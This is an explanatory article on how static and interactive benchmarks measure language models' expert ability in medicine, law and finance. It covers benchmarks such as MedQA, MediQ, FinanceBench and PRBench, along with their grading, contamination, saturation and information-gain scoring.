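# Interactive and Static Question-Answering Tests of Language Models in Medicine, Law and Finance

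## Two ways to test expert ability in a language model

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of text. Researchers measure how close these models come to professional skill by giving them professional problems with known answers, most often from medicine, law and finance. A fixed set of problems with a method of marking is called a benchmark, and benchmarks of expert ability take two forms. In a static test, the model receives all the material at once and gives one answer. In an interactive test, the model's questions or actions determine what information it sees next.

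### One patient, two tests

One question in MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, describes a 40-year-old woman who has had trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness for six weeks. She goes to bed early but lies awake, and when she does sleep she wakes too early. No worries keep her up. She has become irritable and hopeless, has lost interest in her work, and denies any thought of suicide. She has lost 4 kg in a few weeks and drinks a glass of wine each night in place of dinner. She has no notable medical history and takes no medicines. The question asks which treatment is best and offers two sedatives, diazepam and zolpidem, and two antidepressants, paroxetine and trazodone. Much of the problem is recognizing that a complaint about sleep may be a sign of depression, and the case includes all the information needed to do so.

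*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned questions of this kind into interviews. The model under test gets the opening line of the case (age, sex and main complaint), the question and its four options. The remaining facts, ten short statements in this woman's case, go to a second language model that plays the patient. At each turn the first model must decide whether it knows enough to choose a drug or should ask something. In the worked example it asks what time she usually goes to bed, and the patient replies that she goes to bed early but cannot fall asleep. The answer is true but barely helps the model choose a drug, and it does not learn about the hopelessness, the weight loss or the wine until it asks about them.

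The ten statements form a hidden case file, which contains the full facts of a case and is released only in response to questions from the model under test. The model playing the patient is called a simulated patient, or a simulated client in a legal test. The model under test works as an agent, meaning that it runs in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action.

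In a written exam question, it is easy to miss how much of the information-gathering somebody has already done. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced MedQA, includes a sample question about a 27-year-old man with pain on urination. When asked about recent travel, he admits to unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. The answer is chlamydia. The question writer had already thought to ask about travel, so a model that picks the right option shows that it can use the fact, but not whether it would have asked for it.

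### Marking the answer

Marking a multiple-choice question only requires comparing letters. Most professional work has no options to choose from, and a free-text answer such as a treatment plan needs a judge. One solution is a rubric, in which experts list the points a good answer must contain and the marks each is worth. A rubric for the sleepless woman might give marks for naming depression, checking for suicidal thoughts, and warning about combining alcohol with sedating drugs.

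Expert marking is slow and expensive, so many tests use a model grader, a language model that marks answers against a reference answer or a rubric. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) hid the options on MedQA and two similar question sets and had each model write its own answer. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not being tested, then judged whether each answer agreed with the official one, using the same instructions each time. An independent expert checked 50 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 49. That is reassuring, but 50 is a small sample of the more than 30,000 answers the grader marked.

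Graders also need a rule for answers that nearly match the official one. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) accepts a diagnosis that is more specific than the official one (malignant melanoma for melanoma) and rejects one that is more general. Other tests have a middle grade for partly correct answers. The same performance can therefore get different scores on two benchmarks.

### Does the test measure what its makers claim?

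Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It depends on both the test and the claim the test is used to support. A written case about a depressed patient who cannot sleep is a fair test of whether a model knows which drug suits that patient. It is weak evidence that the model could see the patient in a clinic, because real patients do not arrive with the relevant facts already picked out.

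Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hx2Dx* that expert-level accuracy on medical benchmarks made of complete written cases reflects inference from evidence somebody has already selected, while diagnosis also depends on finding the evidence. In support, they presented 1,000 cases both as complete written cases and as encounters the model had to conduct itself. Every model they tested was less accurate in the encounters.

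Interactive tests have a validity problem of their own. A language model plays the patient, so skill at questioning a cooperative program may not carry over to a frightened or forgetful person.

### Several turns do not make a test interactive

A multi-turn test contains several exchanges, but it is still static if its makers fixed the earlier exchanges in advance.

A static test might show the model a transcript in which a doctor has asked the same woman about her bedtime and her mood, and she has answered both questions. The model writes the doctor's next line, a grader marks it, and the case ends. The model may write an excellent question, and a rubric can award marks for it, but nobody answers. The test therefore cannot show whether the model would have understood the reply, followed it up or stopped asking at a sensible point. The model also had no part in the first two questions. For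 these reasons, Ravenda and colleagues class HealthBench as static. This benchmark includes health conversations and marks the replies against criteria from clinicians.

A test that lets the model ask anything may also come close to a static one if the simulated patient is too talkative. Ravenda and colleagues warn that a patient who answers one open question by reciting most of the file rewards models that ask little, and they instruct theirs to reply briefly, in lay terms, and only to the question. How much the model learns before it asks anything matters for the same reason. MediQ supplies the complaint and the four possible answers at the start. Sanghvi and colleagues regard that as giving away part of the diagnosis, and their own test opens with only a standard "What brings you in today?"

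### People and records

Professionals get missing facts from people and from records, and each takes a different skill. A patient or client answers in everyday words, mentions what seems important to them, and may forget things or leave out what is embarrassing. Professionals can see exactly what a record contains, but only if they know which record to request. The sleepless woman can describe her mood, but questioning her won't reveal her thyroid hormone level, so somebody has to decide that the test is worth ordering.

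Hx2Dx Arena, a benchmark by Ravenda and colleagues, separates what the patient can report from examination and test results. Its cases come from reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. From each report, the team made a script for the patient, limited to what a patient could plausibly know, and a registry of every examination and test in the report, with the original values and images. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit. It then has at most 50 turns to question the patient, request items from the registry and commit to a diagnosis. *ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides its 150,000 cases, which come from electronic health records, in the same way. In MediQ, by contrast, the simulated patient has the whole record, so the model asks the patient about blood tests as well as mood.

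Professions differ in how much they rely on each of the two sources. A lawyer at a first meeting depends heavily on the client, whose account may be incomplete or wrong. A financial analyst depends mostly on records such as annual reports, regulatory filings and price databases. The difficulty there is finding the right figure for the right year and showing where it came from.

### History

Static tests came first. Jin and colleagues released MedQA in 2020 and published it in *Applied Sciences* in July 2021. They collected freely available online questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, including mock papers. The English part has 12,723 questions. The team randomly deleted one wrong option from each of these, leaving four. Random guessing would therefore score 25% on average, and the best system they tried scored 36.7%.

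In finance, *FinQA* followed in 2021. Financial experts wrote its questions about company reports and recorded the steps of each calculation. Models at the time did far worse on it than human experts. According to *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners* (2023), the data set has 8,281 questions and draws on the earnings reports of large American companies from 1999 to 2019. Each answer is a number, and each question comes with the passage needed to work it out, so the model doesn't have to search the reports. FinanceBench (2023) also has questions about listed companies' public filings.

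In law, *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) assembles 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of them created by lawyers who joined the project as co-authors. It sorts the tasks into six types of legal reasoning, including spotting the legal issue in a set of facts, recalling the relevant rule and applying it. One example used to explain these types asks for the principal place of business of an invented manufacturer that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. A lawyer who knows the Supreme Court's rule, which looks to where senior officers direct the company, will answer California. The problem supplies all the facts needed to apply the rule, whereas a real client might not think to mention where the headquarters is.

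Two interactive tests from 2024 have become common points of comparison for later work. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) used language models in four roles: the doctor under test, a patient, a "measurement agent" that reports examination results, and a moderator that compares the final diagnosis with the correct one. The doctor had 20 exchanges to reach a diagnosis. A model's accuracy on MedQA only weakly predicted its accuracy on this test. The paper compared this result with a study in which medical residents' licensing exam scores were a poor predictor of their performance on the job. *MediQ* (Li and colleagues), presented at NeurIPS in December 2024, found that models given the chance to question the patient asked nothing in most cases and answered from the opening line.

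### MedQA scores in 2026

Meanwhile, the best static-test score on US medical licensing-exam questions had risen from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, according to Schmidgall and colleagues. Scores on these questions are usually compared with a pass mark of 60% and a human expert score of 87%.

Scores have since come close to 100%. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran 14 models on the 1,273 English test questions in September 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first at 94.66%. The weakest, a small model from 2024, scored 67.5%, which is a passing score. In October Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, recorded 96.86% for GPT-6.1 Sol on its low reasoning setting, or 40 wrong answers out of 1,273.

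MedQA therefore no longer does much to distinguish the leading models or show further progress. Freyer and colleagues also give two reasons for caution in treating the score as a measure of medical skill. First, the questions have been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them and their answers. The team did not measure the extent of this contamination. Second, the questions are written to be answerable from the facts given, but a real patient's record may not contain enough information to settle the answer. The result also does not extend to every medical exam. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams, Nananukul and Kejriwal's best models reached 83.8%, against an expert score of 90%.

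Scores like these raise three questions. What do static scores miss, after accounting for answer options, contamination and complete case descriptions? What does interaction add, and would a result with a simulated patient or client hold up with a real one? And what is "expert level" measured against? An expert reference point is any measure of human professional performance against which people compare a model's score. Examples include the 87% on MedQA, a pass mark, and the performance of doctors who work through the same cases under the same conditions as the model. A model can score well above one of these reference points and below another.

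## How a static benchmark is built and what its score measures

The makers of a static benchmark usually start with existing documents and turn them into questions, called items, each with a fixed correct answer. They usually mark by exact match, so an answer counts only if it is the same as the one in the answer key. The score is the share of items the model gets right. The choices of documents, items and marking rule all limit what a high score can mean.

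### From documents to questions

Medical benchmarks often reuse exam questions. MedQA takes its questions, options and answers from medical licensing exams. A MedQA score therefore measures how well a model answers the questions that examiners chose to ask, in the format they chose.

Court decisions take more work to turn into a benchmark because they weren't written as questions. When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add a short statement of what that court decided, known as the holding. CaseHOLD, a legal benchmark, removes these statements and has the model pick the judge's original statement from a list that also contains holdings from other cases. Software can do most of this, so the benchmark is large. *PLawBench* (2026), which compares legal benchmarks, puts it at more than 53,000 items. But a model can do well by choosing the holding whose vocabulary matches the surrounding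 passage, and no item tests whether the earlier case supports the judge's argument.

For finance, *Show Your Work* (2026) used 90 filings, the latest annual and quarterly reports that 45 large American companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by 15 November 2026. The answer key came from the machine-readable tags that companies attach to the figures in these filings, which record each figure's value, unit and period. Each question names an item, a company and a period, and comes with three pages in random order. Usually these are the page with the answer, the page next to it and a random one, but in 125 of the 1,000 questions the figure is on none of the three pages and the correct response is "not found".

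Exact match is awkward with numbers, because a company that reports in millions prints $1.25 billion as 1,250. *Show Your Work* therefore requires the model to give the value and the scale separately. The model must also quote the text that contains the figure, and a program checks that the quotation appears word for word on the cited page. A correct number fails if it has no supporting quotation.

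The precision of a score depends on the number of questions. On MedQA's 1,273 English test questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. On a test of 150 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of about 8 points. A one-point lead on either test is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### One exam question taken apart

One MedQA question describes a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer who has had ringing in his ear for two days. He had his first course of chemotherapy a week ago. A hearing test shows a 45-decibel loss of the kind caused by damage to the inner ear or its nerve. The test-taker must choose how the unnamed drug that caused the symptoms produces its benefit from four mechanisms: blocking the proteasome (which breaks down proteins in the cell), over-stabilizing microtubules (part of the cell's skeleton), generating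 free radicals, and cross-linking DNA. The answer is cross-linking DNA, because the drug is almost certainly cisplatin, a standard treatment for bladder cancer that often damages hearing.

Every detail the writer included points toward cisplatin, including the measured hearing loss. The case omits whether the man heard well before the chemotherapy, whether he has worked around loud machinery, and whether he has recently taken one of the antibiotics that also damage hearing. A doctor would want to know all of this before blaming the cisplatin, but a test-taker doesn't need it because the question states that a drug caused the symptoms. The question also does not cover whether to give him a second course, which is the decision the doctor would face next.

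A model could reach the right answer in several ways:

- It may have the relevant facts stored from training: cisplatin treats bladder cancer, damages hearing and cross-links DNA.
- It may respond to familiar wording. Bladder cancer, chemotherapy and ringing ears appear together with cisplatin in many study guides, and the question itself has been online for years.
- It may eliminate options. Drugs that over-stabilize microtubules typically cause numbness in the hands and feet, and the best-known drugs that work through free radicals harm the heart or the lungs.
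- It may infer the answer step by step, from the cancer to the likely drug, from the side effect to a check on that guess, and from the drug to its mechanism.

A model could even choose the correct option after wrongly settling on carboplatin, a related drug that can also harm hearing and also cross-links DNA. The correct option earns the same mark however the model reached it.

### Replacing the correct option

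Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how much models depend on seeing the correct answer among the options. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the team kept the 68 in which the new option was correct. Six models answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

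All six models did worse on the altered form. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should score the same on both forms, because the medicine has not changed, so they read the drop as a sign of pattern matching. But the altered form is harder even for someone who reasons well. In the original hearing-loss question, a model only has to find the best of four mechanisms. With the right one gone, it has to be confident that the other three are all wrong, and cisplatin does generate free radicals, which is part of how it harms the ear. No doctors took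 the altered questions, so nobody knows how many points a competent person would lose. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop of 8.8 points runs from 2.7 to 18.9. The experiment is good evidence that the options were helping these models but weaker evidence that they could not reason, and all six models are now old.

### Separating facts from steps

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* (2025) examined the reasoning that models write down before answering. GPT-4o split each written answer into steps, and the researchers scored the steps in two ways.

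The Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose medical content is correct. For each step, GPT-4o picked out the factual claim, looked it up in medical textbooks and judged whether it agreed with them.

Information Gain measures how far each reasoning step moves, on average, toward the correct answer. After every step, a separate small model calculates the probability of the correct answer, given the question and the steps so far. This probability is converted into perplexity, which falls as the probability rises. If PPL₀ is the perplexity before any reasoning and PPLᵢ the perplexity after step i, the gain from step i is PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ. Information Gain is the average gain over all t steps, which simplifies to (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / t because the intermediate values cancel. A model that makes the same overall progress in twice as many steps therefore gets half the score.

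The researchers applied both measures to variants of two small models, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On MedQA, the variants' accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with both measures. On PubMedQA, which has questions about the abstracts of research papers, accuracy correlated much more strongly with knowledge (0.90) than with Information Gain (0.47). Knowledge had the stronger correlation on four of the five medical benchmarks.

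The training results also show that practice at reasoning in other fields did not make up for missing medical facts. One of the two starting models had already been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, mostly on mathematics and programming. After both models received the same medical training, this model scored 35.7% on MedQA and the other scored 62.6%.

The researchers also compared two versions of a model on the hearing-loss question. Both correctly traced the symptoms to chemotherapy. One chose cisplatin and got the answer right. The other followed sensible steps but got the answer wrong because its facts were wrong. It chose carboplatin and attributed the wrong mechanism to it (free radicals).

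These correlations come from a few versions of two small models, and a much larger model will have fewer gaps in its knowledge. The method also assumes that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer, which may not be true. Still, the evidence suggests that much of the difference between weak and stronger models on medical exam questions is whether they know the facts.

### How a new fact should change a judgment

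Much of a doctor's work, unlike an exam question, has no single right answer. Medical schools have long used the script concordance test to assess reasoning under this kind of uncertainty. The test-taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns a new fact and rates how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the merit of the treatment. The usual scale runs from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). An item about the man with bladder cancer might propose that cisplatin caused his hearing loss, then add that a hearing test before the chemotherapy had shown the same loss.

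In a script concordance test, a panel of experts supplies the answer key, and the score reflects how closely the test-taker's judgments agree with the panel's (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, *Script Concordance Tests*, 2008). In the usual method, the panel's most common answer earns full credit, and other answers earn credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six of ten experts answer −2, three answer −1 and one answers 0, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17.

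McCoy and colleagues built a benchmark of 750 such questions from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased. They had responses from 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). In their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored highest of four models, at 63.6%. The final version, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, covered ten models. According to the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 led with 67.8%, GPT-4o scored 63.9% and DeepSeek R1 55.5%. The models matched or beat students on several exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

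The models' main fault was overconfidence. They chose the ends of the scale too often and tended to shift their judgment when the new fact should have made no difference. DeepSeek-R1 lost the least of the six models in the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, yet it trailed GPT-4o by eight points here. Long reasoning seems to help a model reject three wrong options but may not help it recognize that a new fact is irrelevant. The scoring could also explain part of the gap. Expert panels often favor the middle of the scale, so a model that chooses the ends loses credit even when it has the direction right.

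A script concordance test is still static because the test-maker chooses the new fact and when to present it, so the model never has to think to ask for it.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found a similar weakness in 2026 when they tested 21 models on 29 cases revealed in stages. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported that the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, which is the list of diseases that could explain the findings. How serious this failure is depends on how complete a list the researchers required. A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis would not have detected it.

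### Giving the model the right page

The public part of FinanceBench has 150 questions about 84 company filings, which average 143 pages each, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026). Some questions ask for a specific figure or ratio, and others ask for analysis, such as what drove a change in profit margins. A question can be easy once the right page is open, so a model's score can depend on whether it has that page.

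When FinanceBench came out in 2023, GPT-4-Turbo with a search system answered 81% of the questions incorrectly or not at all, according to *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026). Models did much better when they received the exact page. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) found that even when the search software already had the correct filing, its top five passages led to the right page for only 60% of questions. Supplying the right page raised the accuracy of numerical answers.

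Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, ran the comparison on a larger scale. They collected 2,472 SEC filings from 43 companies and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, draft questions about them. Two models then checked every draft, the team threw out any that either model faulted, and people reviewed the rest. The result was 2,500 questions of each of three types. GPT-5 had these scores:

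| Type of question | Right passages supplied | Passages chosen by search software |
|---|---|---|
| One section of one filing | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Comparing companies | 43.6% | 10.8% |
| Following one company over several years | 43.5% | 18.8% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. In the first, GPT-5 also had web search and answered all the questions. The second shows its best result from five search methods, on samples of 500 questions, and the samples in the last two rows include only questions that need five passages or fewer. Those questions should be easier, so having to search for passages probably lowers scores more than the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the search software, which usually found none of the passages needed for questions comparing companies.

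Scores in the left-hand column are also low, even though the model had all the information it needed. Some errors are simple mix-ups. In one example, a model found the correct percentages, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year. Strict marking also lowers the scores, because only complete answers count. DeepSeek-V3.2, which drafted the questions, got 20% of those about a single section fully right and another 63% partly right. Human experts scored between 83% and 92% on the three question types.

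These tests are all static, including the ones with search. In those, the software searches once and gives the results to the model, which cannot discard them and search elsewhere.

*FinanceQA* (2025) includes questions where the figure an analyst needs is not in any document, so the analyst has to make a reasonable assumption. OpenAI's o1 got 86% of the conceptual questions right and 2% of those that called for an assumption. Other models of the time scored between 2% and 4% on the assumption questions. Those models are old now, but the contrast shows how much a benchmark's score can depend on which questions it includes.

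### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. This is hard to avoid when a benchmark comes from public sources, because developers train models on large parts of the internet. A contaminated score reflects both problem-solving and memorized answers, and an outsider who cannot inspect the training data has no direct way to separate them.

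One remedy for contamination is to keep some questions private. For *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial advice, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) released all the questions they used for their scores and kept another set back. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination is a likely cause. However, outsiders cannot check the quality of the private questions.

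Another remedy is to keep making new items. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical benchmark that can be regenerated when the old questions have spread. *JFinBench* (2026) uses the latest Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax and financial planning, and replaces them as new exams come out. Each prompt gives the date of the exam and the date on which the law applies, because a change in tax law can make a right answer wrong.

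Without any tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% on JFinBench and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.6%. If a model scores above 90% on an exam held after its training data ended, it cannot have done so by memorizing the exact questions, which makes it less plausible that contamination accounts for most of the high scores on older exams of the same kind. New exams do repeat the topics and style of old ones, so practice on past papers still helps models, as it helps human candidates.

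### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the leading models, as with MedQA. Some of the questions that a model scoring 96% or 97% on MedQA still misses have disputed or mistaken answers in the key, so a higher score may only mean that the model matches more of the key's errors.

A test can also stop separating models while their scores are still well below 100%. In *Thomson*, a report on a model from the information company Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested ten large models on LegalBench, the collection of 162 legal tasks. All ten scored between 76.8% and 84.3%. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, scored 83.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. On the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, which sets longer legal assignments for agents, the same ten models scored between 55.5% and 86.9%, and the model that came first on LegalBench came last. Thomson Reuters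 was comparing its own model with competitors, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how similar the LegalBench scores were.

Loose marking can produce saturation too, because an overall score that rewards fluent writing can approach its maximum even when the model hasn't completed the required procedure. *InvestPhilBench* tests whether models can apply the methods of famous investors in the right order. Warren Buffett has said that pharmaceutical companies are outside what he understands, so a model applying his checklist to one should reject it at the first step. A model that goes on to discuss the company's share price fails, however good the discussion. On questions about such checklists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0.93 on the benchmark's overall score, but the best models got only about 0.77 when Chen and Qu checked each step separately. They describe the comparison as preliminary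 and warn that different graders marked different models.

### PRBench, a static test that models find hard

Static tests can be difficult. PRBench contains 1,100 tasks, 600 in finance and 500 in law. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals to write them. Those writing legal tasks needed a law degree, and those writing financial tasks needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They drew the tasks from their own work or from questions their clients ask, such as whether to litigate or go to arbitration.

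About 30% of the tasks are multi-turn. For each one, an expert held a conversation with one of three openly available models, and the finished conversation became part of the task. The model under test writes only the next reply, so these tasks are static too.

Every task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 marks, with 19,356 criteria across all tasks. Criteria with negative marks describe faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A reply's score is the marks it earns divided by the most it could earn. For example, a rubric might have positive criteria worth 10, 8, 5 and 3 marks and a fault worth −6. A reply that meets the 10-mark and 5-mark criteria but commits the fault gets 9 marks out of 26, or 0.35. A model's score of 0.37 means that it earned 37% of the marks on average, not that 63% of its replies were wrong.

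A model grader, o4-mini, decides which criteria a reply meets. Akyürek and colleagues compared it with two experts on 101 tasks using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.60 between the grader and the experts and was 0.59 between the two experts. By this measure, the grader was about as good as a second expert. But experts often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, so small differences between models' scores are hard to trust.

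In November 2025, the best scores across all tasks were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the "Hard" subsets of 300 finance and 250 law tasks, they were 0.39 and 0.37. These subsets contain the tasks on which the 20 models had the lowest average scores, so some of the drop follows from the selection. The models commonly made wrong judgments or left out the reasoning that a client would need to check the conclusion. Web search raised o3's score on the hard legal tasks from 0.35 to 0.40, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26.

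Scores have since risen slowly. On the website of Scale Labs, part of the company behind PRBench, Muse Spark 1.3 led the legal ranking in December 2026 with 61.2%. GPT-5 Pro has 49.9% there, matching its 0.50 on the full set of legal tasks, so the comparable rise is from 50% to 61% over about a year. In finance, the same Muse model led in October with 59.5%, up from 51%. To limit contamination, Scale Labs ranks a model only if its developer has not encountered the prompts before. On the hard finance subset, *PoTRE* (2026) reported 0.31 for a DeepSeek model working alone and 0.35 for a system that combined several of its attempts, both below the best result from 2025.

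GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1% on the legal tasks, below GPT-5's 49.0%, although it came out more than a year later. The lower score probably doesn't reflect weaker legal knowledge. Replies earn credit for covering each point the expert listed in the rubric, so a reply can score lower because it is shorter or reflects a different view of what the client needs.

*Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, was also hard for the leading models at first, with a best score of about 66% across 1,346 tasks in fields including law, finance and healthcare. The team told the experts to write tasks that they expected models to rarely pass. A low score on such a test shows that hard problems remain, but it is weak evidence of how well models handle ordinary legal or financial work.

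### The case for static tests

The simplest argument for static tests is that they are cheap. On JFinBench, each question cost about 56 cents with Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting and less than one cent with a small DeepSeek model. A researcher can run thousands of questions in a day without first having to make sure that a simulated patient or client works properly. Exact-match marking adds almost no cost and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment.

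Static tests are also easy to repeat. Every model gets the same text, so a difference in scores comes from the models, their settings or chance, and repeating the test shows how much is due to chance. JFinBench ran each model three times, and most models' overall scores varied by around one point. In an interview, models that ask different questions receive different information, so a researcher who wants to know why one did worse has to separate the effect of its questions from the effect of its knowledge.

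Static tests also measure knowledge that expert work requires. In *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??*, the model that chose carboplatin failed because it lacked a fact that asking the patient more questions would not have supplied. Asking good questions also takes knowledge. A doctor who does not know that cisplatin can damage hearing has less reason to ask about ringing in the ears. A low static score is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a model can do the job. Researchers who study interaction also need the static score as a baseline, to measure how much worse a model does when it has to question a patient than when it is given the complete case.

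## How an interactive test works

An interactive test begins with a short opening. In medicine this might be a patient's age, sex and complaint, in law a client's wish to end a lease early, and in finance a question about a company whose filings are in a searchable database. The model then repeatedly chooses an action, such as questioning the person, ordering a test or searching the records, and receives a reply from the hidden case file. The case ends when the model gives its answer or reaches a limit.

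### The loop as a decision process

In technical terms this is a decision process under partial information, because the model has to act before it knows all the facts. Ravenda and colleagues write the loop out for medical cases, and Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, do the same for puzzles, mathematics and web design. Four symbols are enough to describe it:

- The history, h, is everything the model has seen so far. It starts as the opening line, x₀, and after t turns it is hₜ = (x₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ).
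- An action, a, is one move by the model: a question, a test order, a search or a final answer. The model chooses aₜ from hₜ₋₁, the history up to that point.
- An observation, o, is the reply to an action. It depends on the action and on the hidden case file.
- The budget, T, is the largest number of turns the model may take.

For the sleepless woman from MedQA, x₀ might be her age, her sex and the words "trouble sleeping". If a₁ is a question about her mood, o₁ is her reply that she feels hopeless. If a₂ is an order for a thyroid test, o₂ is the result, or a notice that the file contains no result. The third action might be a diagnosis of depression, which ends the case. A model that first asked about her bedtime would have a different history on which to base all its later choices.

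Yue and colleagues also assign a cost, c(a), to each action. The model must maximize the probability of a correct final answer while keeping its total cost within a budget B. If every action has a cost of 1, B is a limit on the number of turns.

### How much a question is worth

Information theory can be used to score a question before anyone answers it. The score starts from the entropy of the possible diagnoses, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If diagnosis d has probability p(d), the entropy is H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d). When N diagnoses are equally likely, this reduces to log₂ N, which *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) uses to score guessing games. Eight equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 3 bits, and a yes-or-no question that rules out half of them reduces it by one bit.

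The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the reply, with each possible reply weighted by its probability.

Suppose a patient has disease A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322, or about 1.49 bits. A model that had to answer now would answer A and be right half the time.

A patient with A answers yes to question 1 with probability 0.9, and a patient with B or C does so with probability 0.1. The overall chance of a yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. Patients with A account for 0.45 of this, so a yes raises the probability of A to 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Patients with A, B and C answer yes to question 2 with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so the overall chance of a yes is 0.88.

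| | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.485 |
| Question 1, yes (50% chance) | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.566 |
| Question 1, no (50% chance) | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.343 |
| Question 2, yes (88% chance) | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.465 |
| Question 2, no (12% chance) | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.555 |

After Question 1 the average entropy is 0.5 × 0.566 + 0.5 × 1.343 = 0.954, an information gain of 0.53 bits. The model would answer A after a yes and B after a no, and be right 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 54% = 72% of the time. After Question 2 the average entropy is 0.88 × 1.465 + 0.12 × 1.555 = 1.476, a gain of about 0.01 bits. The best guess is A after either reply, and is still right only 50% of the time. Asking a patient about tiredness is often like Question 2, because people with very different illnesses say yes.

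Expected gain agrees fairly well with human judgment. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, showed people 200 pairs of questions from a guessing game without saying where the questions came from. People preferred the question with the higher expected gain in 76.5% of pairs. But models whose questions were about equally informative still differed in how often they found the target. Given the same finished dialogue, some models identified the target more reliably than others, so asking good questions and using the replies well are partly separate skills.

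### Skills that a static item leaves out

The loop tests whether a model looks for the right facts. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) tracked each request that GPT-5.5 made in simulated medical cases. Only 58.7% of requests produced a new fact, while 25.3% asked again for one the model already had and 16.0% matched nothing in the file. The model's diagnoses were right in 33.1% of cases after three requests and 52.5% after twelve. To check whether the wording of requests was the problem, Ling also gave the model a menu of things it could ask about, with the results hidden. On the cases used for that comparison, diagnostic accuracy after three requests was 31.7% with either the menu or free questioning, so the main problem was the choice of what to ask.

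A good questioner also looks for evidence against their first idea. Failing to do so is called anchoring. A doctor who favors A and asks Question 2 will hear a yes 88% of the time and may take it as confirmation, although a yes raises the probability of A only from 50% to 51%. Question 1 does test the idea, because a no would overturn it.

Choosing questions by information gain does not fully prevent anchoring. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) points out that a rule based on entropy can favor tests that leave a confident but wrong belief unchanged. If a model is 95% sure of the wrong disease, a result that cut its confidence to 60% would increase its uncertainty, so the rule would score that result as a loss. The paper got better diagnoses by scoring each test on how much it was likely to change the probabilities, in any direction. The two methods would agree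 on average if the probabilities were exact, but a language model's estimates are often inconsistent.

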